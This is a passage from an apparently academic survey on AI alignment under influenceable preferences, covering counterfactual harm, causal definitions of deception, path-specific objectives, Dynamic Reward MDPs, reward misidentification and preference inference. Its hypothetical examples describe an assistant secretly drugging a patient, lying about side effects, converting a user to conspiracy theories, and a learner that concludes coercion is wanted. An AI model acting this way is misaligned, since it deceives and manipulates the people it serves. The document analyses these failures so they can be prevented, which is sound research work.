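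A simplified case illustrates the idea of the proof. Half of all patients survive a disease untreated, and half survive with either a red or a blue tablet, one of which the assistant must give. The blue tablet gives every patient a 50% chance of survival, regardless of whether they would have lived untreated. It therefore kills a quarter of all patients who would otherwise have lived, so its harm is 0.25, measured as a share of all patients. The red tablet might do nothing, for a harm of 0, or it might save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have lived, for a harm of 0.5. A trial shows 50% survival in both cases. A factual objective must therefore rank the tablets the same way in both, and any ranking allows the more harmful choice in at least one of them.

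This is a sound argument against relying on factual objectives, but it also exposes a weakness in the alternative. If no trial can distinguish the two red tablets, an agent that calculates harm cannot do so from trial data either, and has to get the causal model from somewhere else. Richens and colleagues mostly assume that the model is known, and note that without it one can still calculate an upper limit on the harm. For both treatments in the table, the survival rates alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 20 avoidable deaths per 100 patients.

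The complaint "I would not have agreed had I known" raises the same difficulty. Suppose a trial tells half of its patients about a side effect, and 60% of the informed patients agree to take the drug, compared with 90% of the uninformed ones. Of every 100 uninformed patients, 90 agree, but between 30 and 40 of those 90 would have refused if they had known. The number is exactly 30 if the warning never makes anyone more willing to take the drug. We cannot tell from the trial which patients would have refused. A designer can avoid the question by requiring the assistant to mention the side effect before asking for consent, because the patient's informed answer is then an actual event that a reward can depend on.

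Richens and colleagues applied their method to a published model of how patients' symptoms respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100 and no drug as the default, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Slightly lower doses halved the expected harm for a 0.2% smaller improvement, or cut it by 90% for a 2% smaller improvement.

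These percentages correspond to a very small harm, about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg with the model's published parameters, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. The calculation counts symptoms but not side effects. It also assumes that part of the random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same without the drug, which a trial cannot confirm because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

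### When it would have happened anyway

Counterfactual harm does not capture the patient's original complaint about the sedative in her tea. If the assistant had talked to her instead, she would have woken just as rested. The harm is therefore zero, unless her utility already includes a penalty for secret drugging.

Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise has a further problem. Suppose a nurse would have drugged the woman's tea a minute later if the assistant had not. Then the assistant made no difference to whether the woman drank the drug, so the harm is again zero. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In an example by Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him, and the cannonball would have killed him anyway. The simple comparison implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

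Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, respond with a more refined test of causation, in which some facts can be held fixed as they actually were. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. In their definition, an event harms someone if it causes a worse outcome in this sense and that outcome is below a default level of utility. Under the same test, the assistant is responsible for the sedative, because the nurse did not actually drug the tea.

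Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by measuring harm along selected causal paths and ignoring the assistant's effect on the nurse. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller choose the paths that give the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition finds harm where there is none. Suppose an officer leaves a soldier to drown, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. Under the rival definition, if we hold fixed that this other sniper did not fire, the officer's inaction counts as harm, even though no rescue could have succeeded.

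Both definitions also need a default, and choosing it involves much of the moral judgement. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides against it, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore take Robin having no clubs as the default. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received clubs every year, they would take him having clubs as the default. Similarly, a designer who uses an evening of talking as the default for judging the assistant's conduct has already decided what the patient is entitled to expect.

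Other critics doubt that there is usually a fact about what would have happened. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that such accounts get most standard cases wrong, not just unusual ones. In most standard cases, he claims, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor that he would not have been. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are as chancy as our best theories suggest, the standard approach leaves the value of any event indeterminate across a range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Thieme (2026) raises a separate objection in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, contending that no version of the counterfactual account can explain how harm depends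 on grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another.

A designer can still calculate expected harm, because a structural causal model gives a probability for each alternative outcome. But if Wingårdh is right, the expected harm often does not estimate any hidden fact about the patient. It may help a designer choose between treatments, but it is a weaker answer to someone who asks whether the assistant harmed her.

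### A causal diagram of a lie

Deception also depends on what would have happened otherwise, since a liar says something for the sake of its effect. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition from earlier work by Ward and colleagues. It applies to structural causal games, which are causal models with several decision-makers. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

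1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. S intends an outcome if S would be willing to switch to some alternative policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

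Suppose the patient asks whether her tablets have side effects, and the chart lists some. The assistant earns 10 points if she takes the tablets, and 1 point if the record of its answer agrees with the chart. Its answer can affect its reward by two routes:

answer → her belief → her choice → reward

answer → accuracy of the record → reward

If it says "none", she takes the tablets. If it tells her the truth, she refuses.

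| How the reward is calculated | Says "none" | Tells the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As things are | 10 | 1 |
| If she would take the tablets whatever it said | 10 | 11 |
| With her belief as it would be if the assistant said nothing | 5 | 6 |

This case meets all three conditions. The assistant says "none", but would tell the truth if she were certain to take the tablets anyway, so it intends to get her to take them. She would have refused had she seen the chart, so she believes that the tablets have no side effects. The assistant would say "none" whatever the chart listed, so its behaviour does not depend on whether the tablets have side effects, and it does not count as believing that they have none.

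The definition does not mention false statements, so it can also cover a true remark that misleads. But it recognises only beliefs that affect a decision. If nothing in the model depends on whether the patient thinks somebody drugged her, then under the definition she has no belief about it and the assistant cannot deceive her. The designer has to include an action she would have taken if she had thought so, such as complaining.

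To apply the test, the designer needs the causal diagram, the proposition in question and an honest policy for comparison. The designer must also know how both the patient and the assistant would have acted on different information. The designer can find this out for the assistant by running the program again, but needs a model of the patient to find it out for her.

### Removing the reward for influence

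A designer can try to remove an agent's incentive to influence someone instead of detecting the intent to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the causal diagram contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility, so removing every such path rules out the intention.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, calculate the agent's reward as if the "delicate" parts of the state had developed as they would under some default behaviour. A part is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily damage it, as with a person's political beliefs. An agent trained on this reward gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing those parts.

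In one small example, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short route, since it has no incentive to keep the person in place either.

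The last row of the table for the lie applies the same method. Suppose the patient would take the tablets half the time if the assistant said nothing. Her choice then contributes 5 points whatever the assistant says, so telling the truth scores 1 point more because it keeps the record accurate. The designer did not have to decide which beliefs were good for her, but did have to identify her belief as delicate, choose a default and predict what she would have done under it. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to make that prediction: simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freeze that state at its present value. Experiments alone cannot measure these effects beyond a single time step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

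The method removes the reward for good influence along with the bad. Without the point for an accurate record, the assistant would score 5 whether it told the truth or lied, so it would have no reason to inform her. Sahbane and colleagues found this problem using two simple games. In one, a weak player could pretend to be strong to deter an attack, and a path-specific objective made it honest. In the other, a player who knew a number could earn points only by influencing another player's guess, and with a path-specific objective that player learned nothing.

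Their alternative, called shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts a better one only if the test finds no deception. It produced the best honest policy in both games. But it tests every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with few situations but probably not on a hospital ward.

Removing an incentive also does not remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. In their simulation of a content recommender, a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

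A patient's beliefs may not be stable in this sense. Suppose the assistant loses 2 points for the time it takes to explain the side effects. Under the path-specific objective, the truth now scores 4 and "none" still scores 5. The assistant says "none" to save time, with no incentive to influence her. By the causal definition it does not deceive her, but she takes the tablets believing they have no side effects.

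## What if the process changes the person who judges it?

After an assistant has given a patient sedatives every night for a month, she is placid and approves of them, though they would have appalled her a month earlier. A record of the past or a causal model can help a designer build a reward that reproduces her judgment, but the designer still has to choose between her earlier judgment and the later one, which the assistant caused.

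*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Its Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set Θ of cognitive states to the usual states and actions. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how a person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The transition probabilities, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), describe how an action changes both the world and the person.

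### How Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a believer, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He evaluates the two actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

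Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and we score each step by his evaluation at the time. The first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores 100, so constant exposure over H steps totals −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200. Doing nothing totals 10H.

| Steps | Do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

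For horizons of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic environments with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return to the first. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, changing the person becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, no matter how much reward is lost at first.

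Habits can have the same effect as persuasion. In a thought experiment based on the cooking game Overcooked, a person gets θ units of enjoyment from each onion they put in a pot and 1 − θ from each plate they fetch. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. Someone who starts by enjoying only plates (θ = 0) reaches θ = 0.5 after one onion and 0.75 after two. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who prefers adding onions gets more enjoyment from each soup. A robot that maximises the person's enjoyment therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person comes to enjoy adding onions.

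Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Over three steps, natural Bob gives doing nothing a total of 30 and constant exposure a total of −300, while believing Bob gives doing nothing −300 and constant exposure 300. Each judges all three steps by his own standards, even the steps when Bob would hold the other's standards.

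### Can the state include the judge?

A designer could make the reward state-based again by adding θ to the state, as with the promise to wake the patient. But the reward must still give each step a single number, and natural Bob and believing Bob disagree about what that number should be. Using Bob's evaluation at the time, the obvious choice, would bring back the rule that turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

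If the state includes the full history, a state-based reward can express any way of scoring trajectories, as Carroll and colleagues prove. The form of the reward therefore can't settle whose evaluation counts, because a state-based reward can be written for every answer.

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she rates being left alone 10 and being nudged −100. When energised, she rates them −100 and 100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but her case is mathematically identical to his, so no rule that uses only these numbers can do both.

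Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this depends partly on what the model leaves out. For instance, Diana may have signed up for a trainer, while Bob never asked anyone to change his worldview. A designer could record this difference in the state, but would first have to decide that it matters.

### Eight answers to whose evaluation counts

The paper compares eight notions of alignment, each a way to score what an AI does to someone whose preferences can change. One test case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, the greatest ambition of a man named Derek is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate living as a poet once he became one.

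| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
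| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

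Final reward gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate. It makes converting Bob worthwhile even over a single step, because once Bob believes, he rates his own conversion at 100. The placid patient's approval would likewise justify the whole month of sedatives. Final reward assumes that people judge best in retrospect, which is reasonable when nothing has tampered with their judgement. Carroll and colleagues think that training language models on human ratings resembles final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it, though they note that the comparison requires several simplifying assumptions.

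Maximizing real-time reward can even override a preference that every version of the person shares. Suppose the patient, while alert, rates a night of talking 5 and a drugged night 0. The drug makes her placid by the next night, when she rates talking 25 and being drugged 20. A night of talking makes her alert again. (The numbers are from an abstract example in the paper.) She prefers talking by 5 points in both states, but three nights of talking total 15, while two drugged nights followed by one of talking total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

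Someone who cares only about how she feels might accept this result, since the placid patient feels better. That defence requires the numbers to use the same scale in both moods. If we divide all the numbers Bob has as a believer by 100, he still ranks every policy as before. Constant exposure then totals −100 + (H − 1), which never exceeds 10H, so converting him is never worthwhile. We can't determine which scale is right from his choices as a believer.

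Asking each Bob to report how strongly he feels would not help either. Natural Bob could report a larger penalty to prevent his conversion, believing Bob could respond with a larger reward, and the two could keep raising their numbers forever.

#### Trusting the person at the start

Using the person's initial reward function avoids this contest because it ignores how the person later changes. An assistant that used the patient's original evaluation would get no reward for her placid approval. But if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the AI meets him, it will keep showing them to him, and if he happens to stop believing them, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, in the kitchen, a robot serving someone who at first enjoys only plates would stop them from touching an onion, in case they came to like it.

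Initial reward can also lead an AI to change someone it has no incentive to change. For example, Derek wants to be a poet, so the AI makes him one, but as a side effect he comes to dislike poetry. He then rates each step at −10, and in similar examples there is no limit to how miserable the later person can be.

With myopic reward, an AI considers only the next step, so it cannot plan to benefit later from changing someone. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click right away, even though it makes the reader trust later recommendations less. With a longer horizon, the AI can account for that loss of trust, but it can also use slower kinds of influence. In one artificial example in the paper, changing the person is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

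It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A video service may choose each recommendation separately, by predicting how long the user will keep watching. Carroll and colleagues show that if the service repeatedly retrains its predictor on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the service converges on the policy that long-term planning would have found.

#### Trusting the person the AI did not change

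Natural shifts reward uses the evaluations the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This lets people change their minds. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues work similarly. But the reward gives an AI no credit for helping someone develop in a way they would not have on their own. Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the AI still makes him a poet.

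Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids the AI from changing how the person's evaluations develop. In most of the paper's examples, the only acceptable policy is then to do nothing. A therapist under the same rule could not change how a client felt about anything.

#### Choosing one version, or asking them all

Privileged reward lets the designer pick the version of the person whose evaluation counts. That version might never exist, such as the patient as she would be if she knew more and thought more clearly. A good choice can lead to a good result, but the designer has to make the moral judgement that the other notions are meant to avoid. Even a good choice can produce someone who rejects it, as happens when the AI adopts Derek's ambition.

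ParetoUD requires a policy π to be at least as good as doing nothing for every cognitive state the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged from θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one such that any other passing policy that is better for some versions of the person is worse for others. Suppose Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher Taylor might become disagree about which career is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either. The versions of Bob do not all agree that doing nothing is worst. Natural Bob loses 110 points each time the AI shows him conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing, so he vetoes any exposure.

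These small examples prove only that each notion can go wrong or leave the AI with little to do, but the reason is fairly general. If a changed person's evaluation counts, an AI can raise its score by making that person easier to please. A designer can prevent this by counting only evaluations that the AI cannot affect, but then the AI gets no credit for good teaching or therapy either.

If every version of a person has a veto, the AI can give such help only when they all agree. Even versions that would exist only if the AI manipulated the person get a veto. For example, if the placid patient would rather not hear about her medication, then under ParetoUD the assistant may not explain it to the alert patient who wants to know, even if the assistant never makes her placid.

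### When is a change legitimate?

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible changes in preferences from manipulation. Designers need some such distinction to let an AI help people change without permitting every change it could cause. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes a duty for AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor to prevent legitimate ones.

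One option is to ask the person beforehand. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Prior consent protects people from changes they would hate, but if it always overrides later requests, Alice can never change her mind. Requiring prior consent also rules out changes that people could appreciate only after going through them.

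L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed another option in 2019: a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge may have produced that judgement, as with the placid patient. He suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe the first requirement of ParetoUD as a generalisation of his test.

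Taken literally, Pettigrew's test rules out nudging Diana off the couch when she is tired and doesn't want the nudge. But he asks for people's overall judgement, which can give weight to what they value at other times. Tired Diana might resent the nudge and still think that, all things considered, she should have it. The test also works better as a check on a proposed change than as a goal. *Legitimate Deliberation* argues that a system built to maximise people's endorsement would probably find flaws in how they decide what to endorse. Such a system could meet Pettigrew's test by manipulating the patient before asking for her first answer.

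#### Judging how the change happened

A third approach is to examine the process itself. Suppose two patients are equally calm tonight, one because she took up meditation and the other because of the sedatives in her tea. Both approve of their evenings. We can reasonably trust the first patient's approval and doubt the second's, but their cognitive states may be the same. If they are, a state-based reward that includes θ cannot treat them differently unless the state also records how each became calm.

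A history-based reward could use the person's most recent judgement from before any unacceptable influence changed them. If a patient became placid by meditating, the reward would use their placid judgement, but if a drug made them placid, it would use their earlier, alert judgement. The difficulty is in specifying which influences are acceptable.

False beliefs are the easiest case. If the assistant changed the patient's mind by lying about side effects, a designer can ask what she would want if she knew the truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this works only when preferences change because people learn something. Preferences can also change through drift, choice or transformation, without becoming better informed. A sedative that dulls her objections without changing her beliefs also leaves her no better informed.

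People's moral judgments can drift without an AI's influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that the way several participants made moral decisions changed significantly over time. It argues that an AI should follow a change if the later decisions reflect better-formed preferences, but perhaps not if people had just stopped considering all the information. The answers alone may not show which happened.

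A natural standard for other kinds of change is whether the person chose the process and could have stopped it, which favours meditation over secret sedatives. But this standard would rule out some processes that many people would consider legitimate. For example, a patient who wants to give up sleeping tablets might ask the staff to ignore her if she begs for one on the third night, so that she can't stop the process she chose. Applying the standard also requires facts about the past and about what could have happened, which raises the difficulties of both.

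People's own views about how they may be changed could supply part of the standard. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences. A Dynamic Reward MDP could represent them as a penalty for moving from one cognitive state to another, although Carroll and colleagues leave this extension to others. The alert patient could then penalise being made placid by a drug. The placid patient might want to remove that penalty, which again raises the question of whether her judgment before or after the drug should count. The economist David George argued in 2001 that such second-order preferences usually do not change when first-order ones do. If so, the patient may enjoy her sedated evenings and still disapprove of secret drugging.

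#### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, so designers should regulate it. They criticise ParetoUD because inaction always counts as acceptable under it and would probably often be its recommendation. (It does not always win, as Taylor's choice of career shows.) They propose that an AI should improve its best estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints:

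- The person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values should not conflict too much.
- At the end, the person should not seriously regret how things went.
- The AI should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- Factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences should not grow, on average.
- The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

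The sedated patient could easily meet the first two, since a placid person may have few inner conflicts and few regrets. The fourth would rule out secretly drugging her tea if her beliefs about the tea affected what she wanted, but not if the assistant told her about the drug once she was too placid to mind. The fifth makes little difference if the assistant is confident that she likes her evenings.

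That leaves the limit on influence. At each step t, it compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ δ_max

Here d is a measure of distance and δ_max is the largest allowed difference. A second limit applies to the sum of these differences over time. A month of sedatives might well exceed both limits, but a month of honest conversation that changed her equally would exceed them too. Both limits measure only how much she changed, so they don't capture her original objection to how the assistant changed her.

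The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, since pupils are supposed to change. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction. If the patient was already dependent on sedatives when the assistant arrived, then under that baseline helping her to stop would count as a large influence and leaving her dependent as none.

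*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose norms change, and studies how the effects of alignment depend on social networks and differences between people. In a ward full of patients the assistant has sedated, a new patient it has never drugged may also come to see sedation as normal.

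## Does a restricted reward class hide manipulation from a reward learner?

The eight notions of alignment all assume the system knows how each version of a person evaluates events. A reward learner has to infer this from what people do or say, and it can only infer rewards in its reward class. A class that is too narrow may contain no reward that penalises secretly drugging the patient, while a very wide one may contain a reward under which she is glad of the drug once she has had it. Manipulation can also stay hidden because the people giving feedback never see it, or because the learner has the wrong model of how people choose.

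### A strong preference that looks like a coin flip

Suppose people read accounts of two nights, one with talking and one with the secret sedative, and choose the night with talking as better 90% of the time. The learner is restricted to state-only rewards, and its states record only whether the patient is awake, asleep or rested. Both nights pass through the same states, so every reward in the class gives them the same total.

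Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the totals. For this learner, the difference is always 0, so it predicts 50%. Training usually minimises the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. The loss is measured in nats.

Loss when predicting 50%: −ln 0.5 = 0.693

Lowest achievable loss: −0.9·ln 0.9 − 0.1·ln 0.1 = 0.325

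The learned reward is the same for talking and drugging no matter how many comparisons it is trained on, so an assistant trained on that reward will use the sedative if talking fails more often than drugging does.

But the gap can reveal the problem if someone looks for it. If the learner's prediction were right, the chance of 90 or more people out of 100 choosing talking would be less than one in 10¹⁶. Designers often look only at the average loss, though, and if one comparison in 100 involves a secret sedative, the gap raises that average by only 0.004 nats. A perfect model would also have a loss of 0.693 if people were evenly divided. To tell whether people are divided or the learner is missing something, a designer can ask many people to compare the same pair, or train a second learner that has access to the whole history and see where it predicts better.

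### When a harmless feature stands in for honesty

Suppose the state also records whether the bedside lamp is on. In the training data, the assistant always leaves the lamp on when it talks to the patient and turns it off after giving the sedative. The learner can then assign 2.2 points to a lit lamp, predict the 90% correctly and reach the lowest possible loss. New comparisons from the same source will not reveal the mistake. But an assistant that controls the lamp can drug the patient, leave the lamp on and get the same reward as it would for talking.

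Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The learned reward predicts new preferences well, but an agent that maximises it behaves badly. They found this in simulated robots whose learned rewards predicted 93–98% of held-out preferences. One of their causal diagrams matches the lamp example because it includes a feature that affects people's preferences but that the learner cannot observe.

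If the correlation is imperfect, the data contain evidence of the problem. Suppose the lamp is on during the honest night in 95% of the pairs and on during the drugged night in the other 5%. People then choose the lit night 86% of the time, and the learner's average loss is 0.405, not far above 0.325. But its loss on the reversed pairs is about 1.8, much worse than guessing. A designer who examined the learner's worst predictions would find people choosing a dark, honest night over a lit, drugged one.

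Stronger optimisation makes the mistake more harmful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part q and a spurious part s, so that r = αq + (1 − α)s. Training multiplies the initial probability of each output by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ makes the system follow the reward more closely. Suppose α = 0.4 and the assistant is initially equally likely to talk in the dark (q = 1, s = 0) or to drug her with the lamp on (q = 0, s = 1). Training raises the probability of drugging her to 55% when λ = 1, 88% when λ = 0.1 and over 99.99% when λ = 0.02.

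The obvious remedy is to ask people about cases that separate the two features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on methods that detect statistically which features the teaching data leave underspecified, and directs people's attention to those features. It assumes that the robot already has a list of candidate features, so a learner with no feature for the dose would not ask about the dose. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations cannot distinguish a feature people don't value from one they weren't attending to. Its robot describes in ordinary language what it has inferred people want. If it told a patient that she seemed to like the lamp on, she could reply that the lamp didn't matter to her.

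### A wide class that makes coercion look welcome

These examples suggest giving the learner a wider class, but the researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a thought experiment in which a wide class causes the problem. An AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. It considers several rewards the person might have:

| The person's possible reward | Value if the AI forces heroin | Value if it leaves them alone |
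| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly dislikes heroin | −2 | 2 |
| Mildly dislikes heroin | −1 | 1 |
| Is indifferent | 0 | 0 |
| Mildly likes heroin | 1 | −1 |
| Strongly likes heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Strongly likes heroin if the AI forces it on them, mildly dislikes it otherwise | 2 | 1 |

The last row is one of 20 conditional rewards that combine different attitudes for the two situations.

The AI initially assigns a 45% probability to each kind of dislike. Even if it assigned the remaining 10% entirely to a strong liking, forcing heroin on the person would have an expected value of 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15. Leaving the person alone would have an expected value of 1.15, so the AI does that.

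Then the AI learns how people react. Someone who has had heroin forced on them desperately seeks more, and someone left alone mildly avoids it. The AI assumes that people are rational, meaning that their actions always match their rewards. Only the conditional reward in the last row fits both reactions. Under that reward, forcing heroin on someone is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1. The AI therefore forces heroin on people, treating them worse than before even though it now predicts their behaviour better.

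A history-based class contains all these conditional rewards because the history includes what the AI did. One reward in the class can penalise sleep caused by a secret sedative, and another can assign value to heroin only after the AI has forced someone to take it.

A good objection to comparing 2 with 1 is that the person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them, so their behaviour cannot reveal how the two situations compare. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that follows forced heroin would not change the predicted behaviour, but the AI would then leave them alone. The original figures also rest on the assumption that people who seek something desperately are better off, although an addict may seek heroin to escape withdrawal. The thought experiment therefore shows that the AI's decision can depend on an assumption that observing the person could not correct, but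 it does not prove that a wide class leads to coercion.

### Removing the conditional rewards

Suppose a designer removes the conditional rewards and keeps the other five. Each of the five predicts the same reaction whether or not the AI forces heroin on the person. If the AI assumes the person is rational, all five therefore have zero probability once it has learned both reactions, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The AI no longer concludes that the person wants to be coerced, but it also cannot explain their behaviour.

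Most reward learners assume noisy choice instead, so they always produce some answer. For example, reactions can be numbered from 2 for desperately seeking heroin to −2 for strongly avoiding it, with the five rewards numbered the same way. The probability of reaction a under reward u is then proportional to exp(−β·|a − u|), where β measures how reliably people act on their preferences. Suppose β = 1 and the prior still gives 45% to each kind of dislike, with the remaining 10% split equally among the other three rewards. After both reactions, the AI assigns an 83% probability to the person disliking heroin. Forcing heroin on the person has an expected value of −0.76, so the AI refrains.

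This good result depends on the starting probabilities. If all five rewards start out equally likely, forcing heroin has an expected value of 0.56, so the AI does it. This happens because a noisy-choice model averages the addict's craving with the sober person's avoidance, and the craving is stronger.

The learner can also estimate β. For a mild dislike of heroin, the best-fitting β is 0, which describes someone who acts at random. The learner would then treat the person's behaviour as no evidence of what they want.

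*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses a low β as a warning that the true reward may lie outside the class. In one example, a robot arm learns how to move a cup and considers only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstration keeps the cup away from a person's body, which none of these features describes. The robot ends up assigning roughly equal probability to every reward and favoring the lowest values of β.

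A robot that notices this can stop and ask what the person meant. But Bobu and colleagues also suggest that an assistive robot might sometimes dismiss corrections it cannot explain and carry on. An assistant that followed this rule might ignore a patient's objection to its methods because its reward class could not represent the objection.

The warning also fails if a wrong reward explains the behaviour fairly well, as the lamp did. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with more expressive reward classes, where a missing feature can look like slight noise. The robot then needs much more varied input to show that no single reward explains all of it.

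### Preferences or irrationality?

The addict's behaviour has more than one explanation because the learner has to infer both what people want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner p as a function that turns a person's reward R into their behaviour, or policy π, so p(R) = π. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

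Consider again the nurse who always tells patients what medicine they have had. Three rather absurd explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, and nothing else.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always chooses the worst action by her own lights.

A preference for simple explanations would not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that all three are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, because each adds only a few instructions to a description of the nurse's behaviour. They argue that a reasonable explanation is more complex because it must also specify her biases and how strong they are, though they call this a conjecture. They show more firmly that if a reasonable explanation has planner p and reward R, reversing both gives an explanation of about the same complexity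 that produces the same behaviour. The learner therefore cannot use simplicity even to determine whether the nurse is for or against honesty.

They apply the same reasoning to an AI that can drug or coerce someone. Three explanations fit the person's behaviour before and after:

| What the person wants | Whether the AI overrode their choices |
| --- | --- |
| One thing normally, another after the AI intervenes | No, they are rational throughout |
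| One thing normally, another after the AI intervenes | Yes, but the forced behaviour happens to suit them |
| The same thing throughout | Yes |

Most people would choose the last row for someone forced to take heroin. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" to choose it. These are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and the learner cannot get them from observation.

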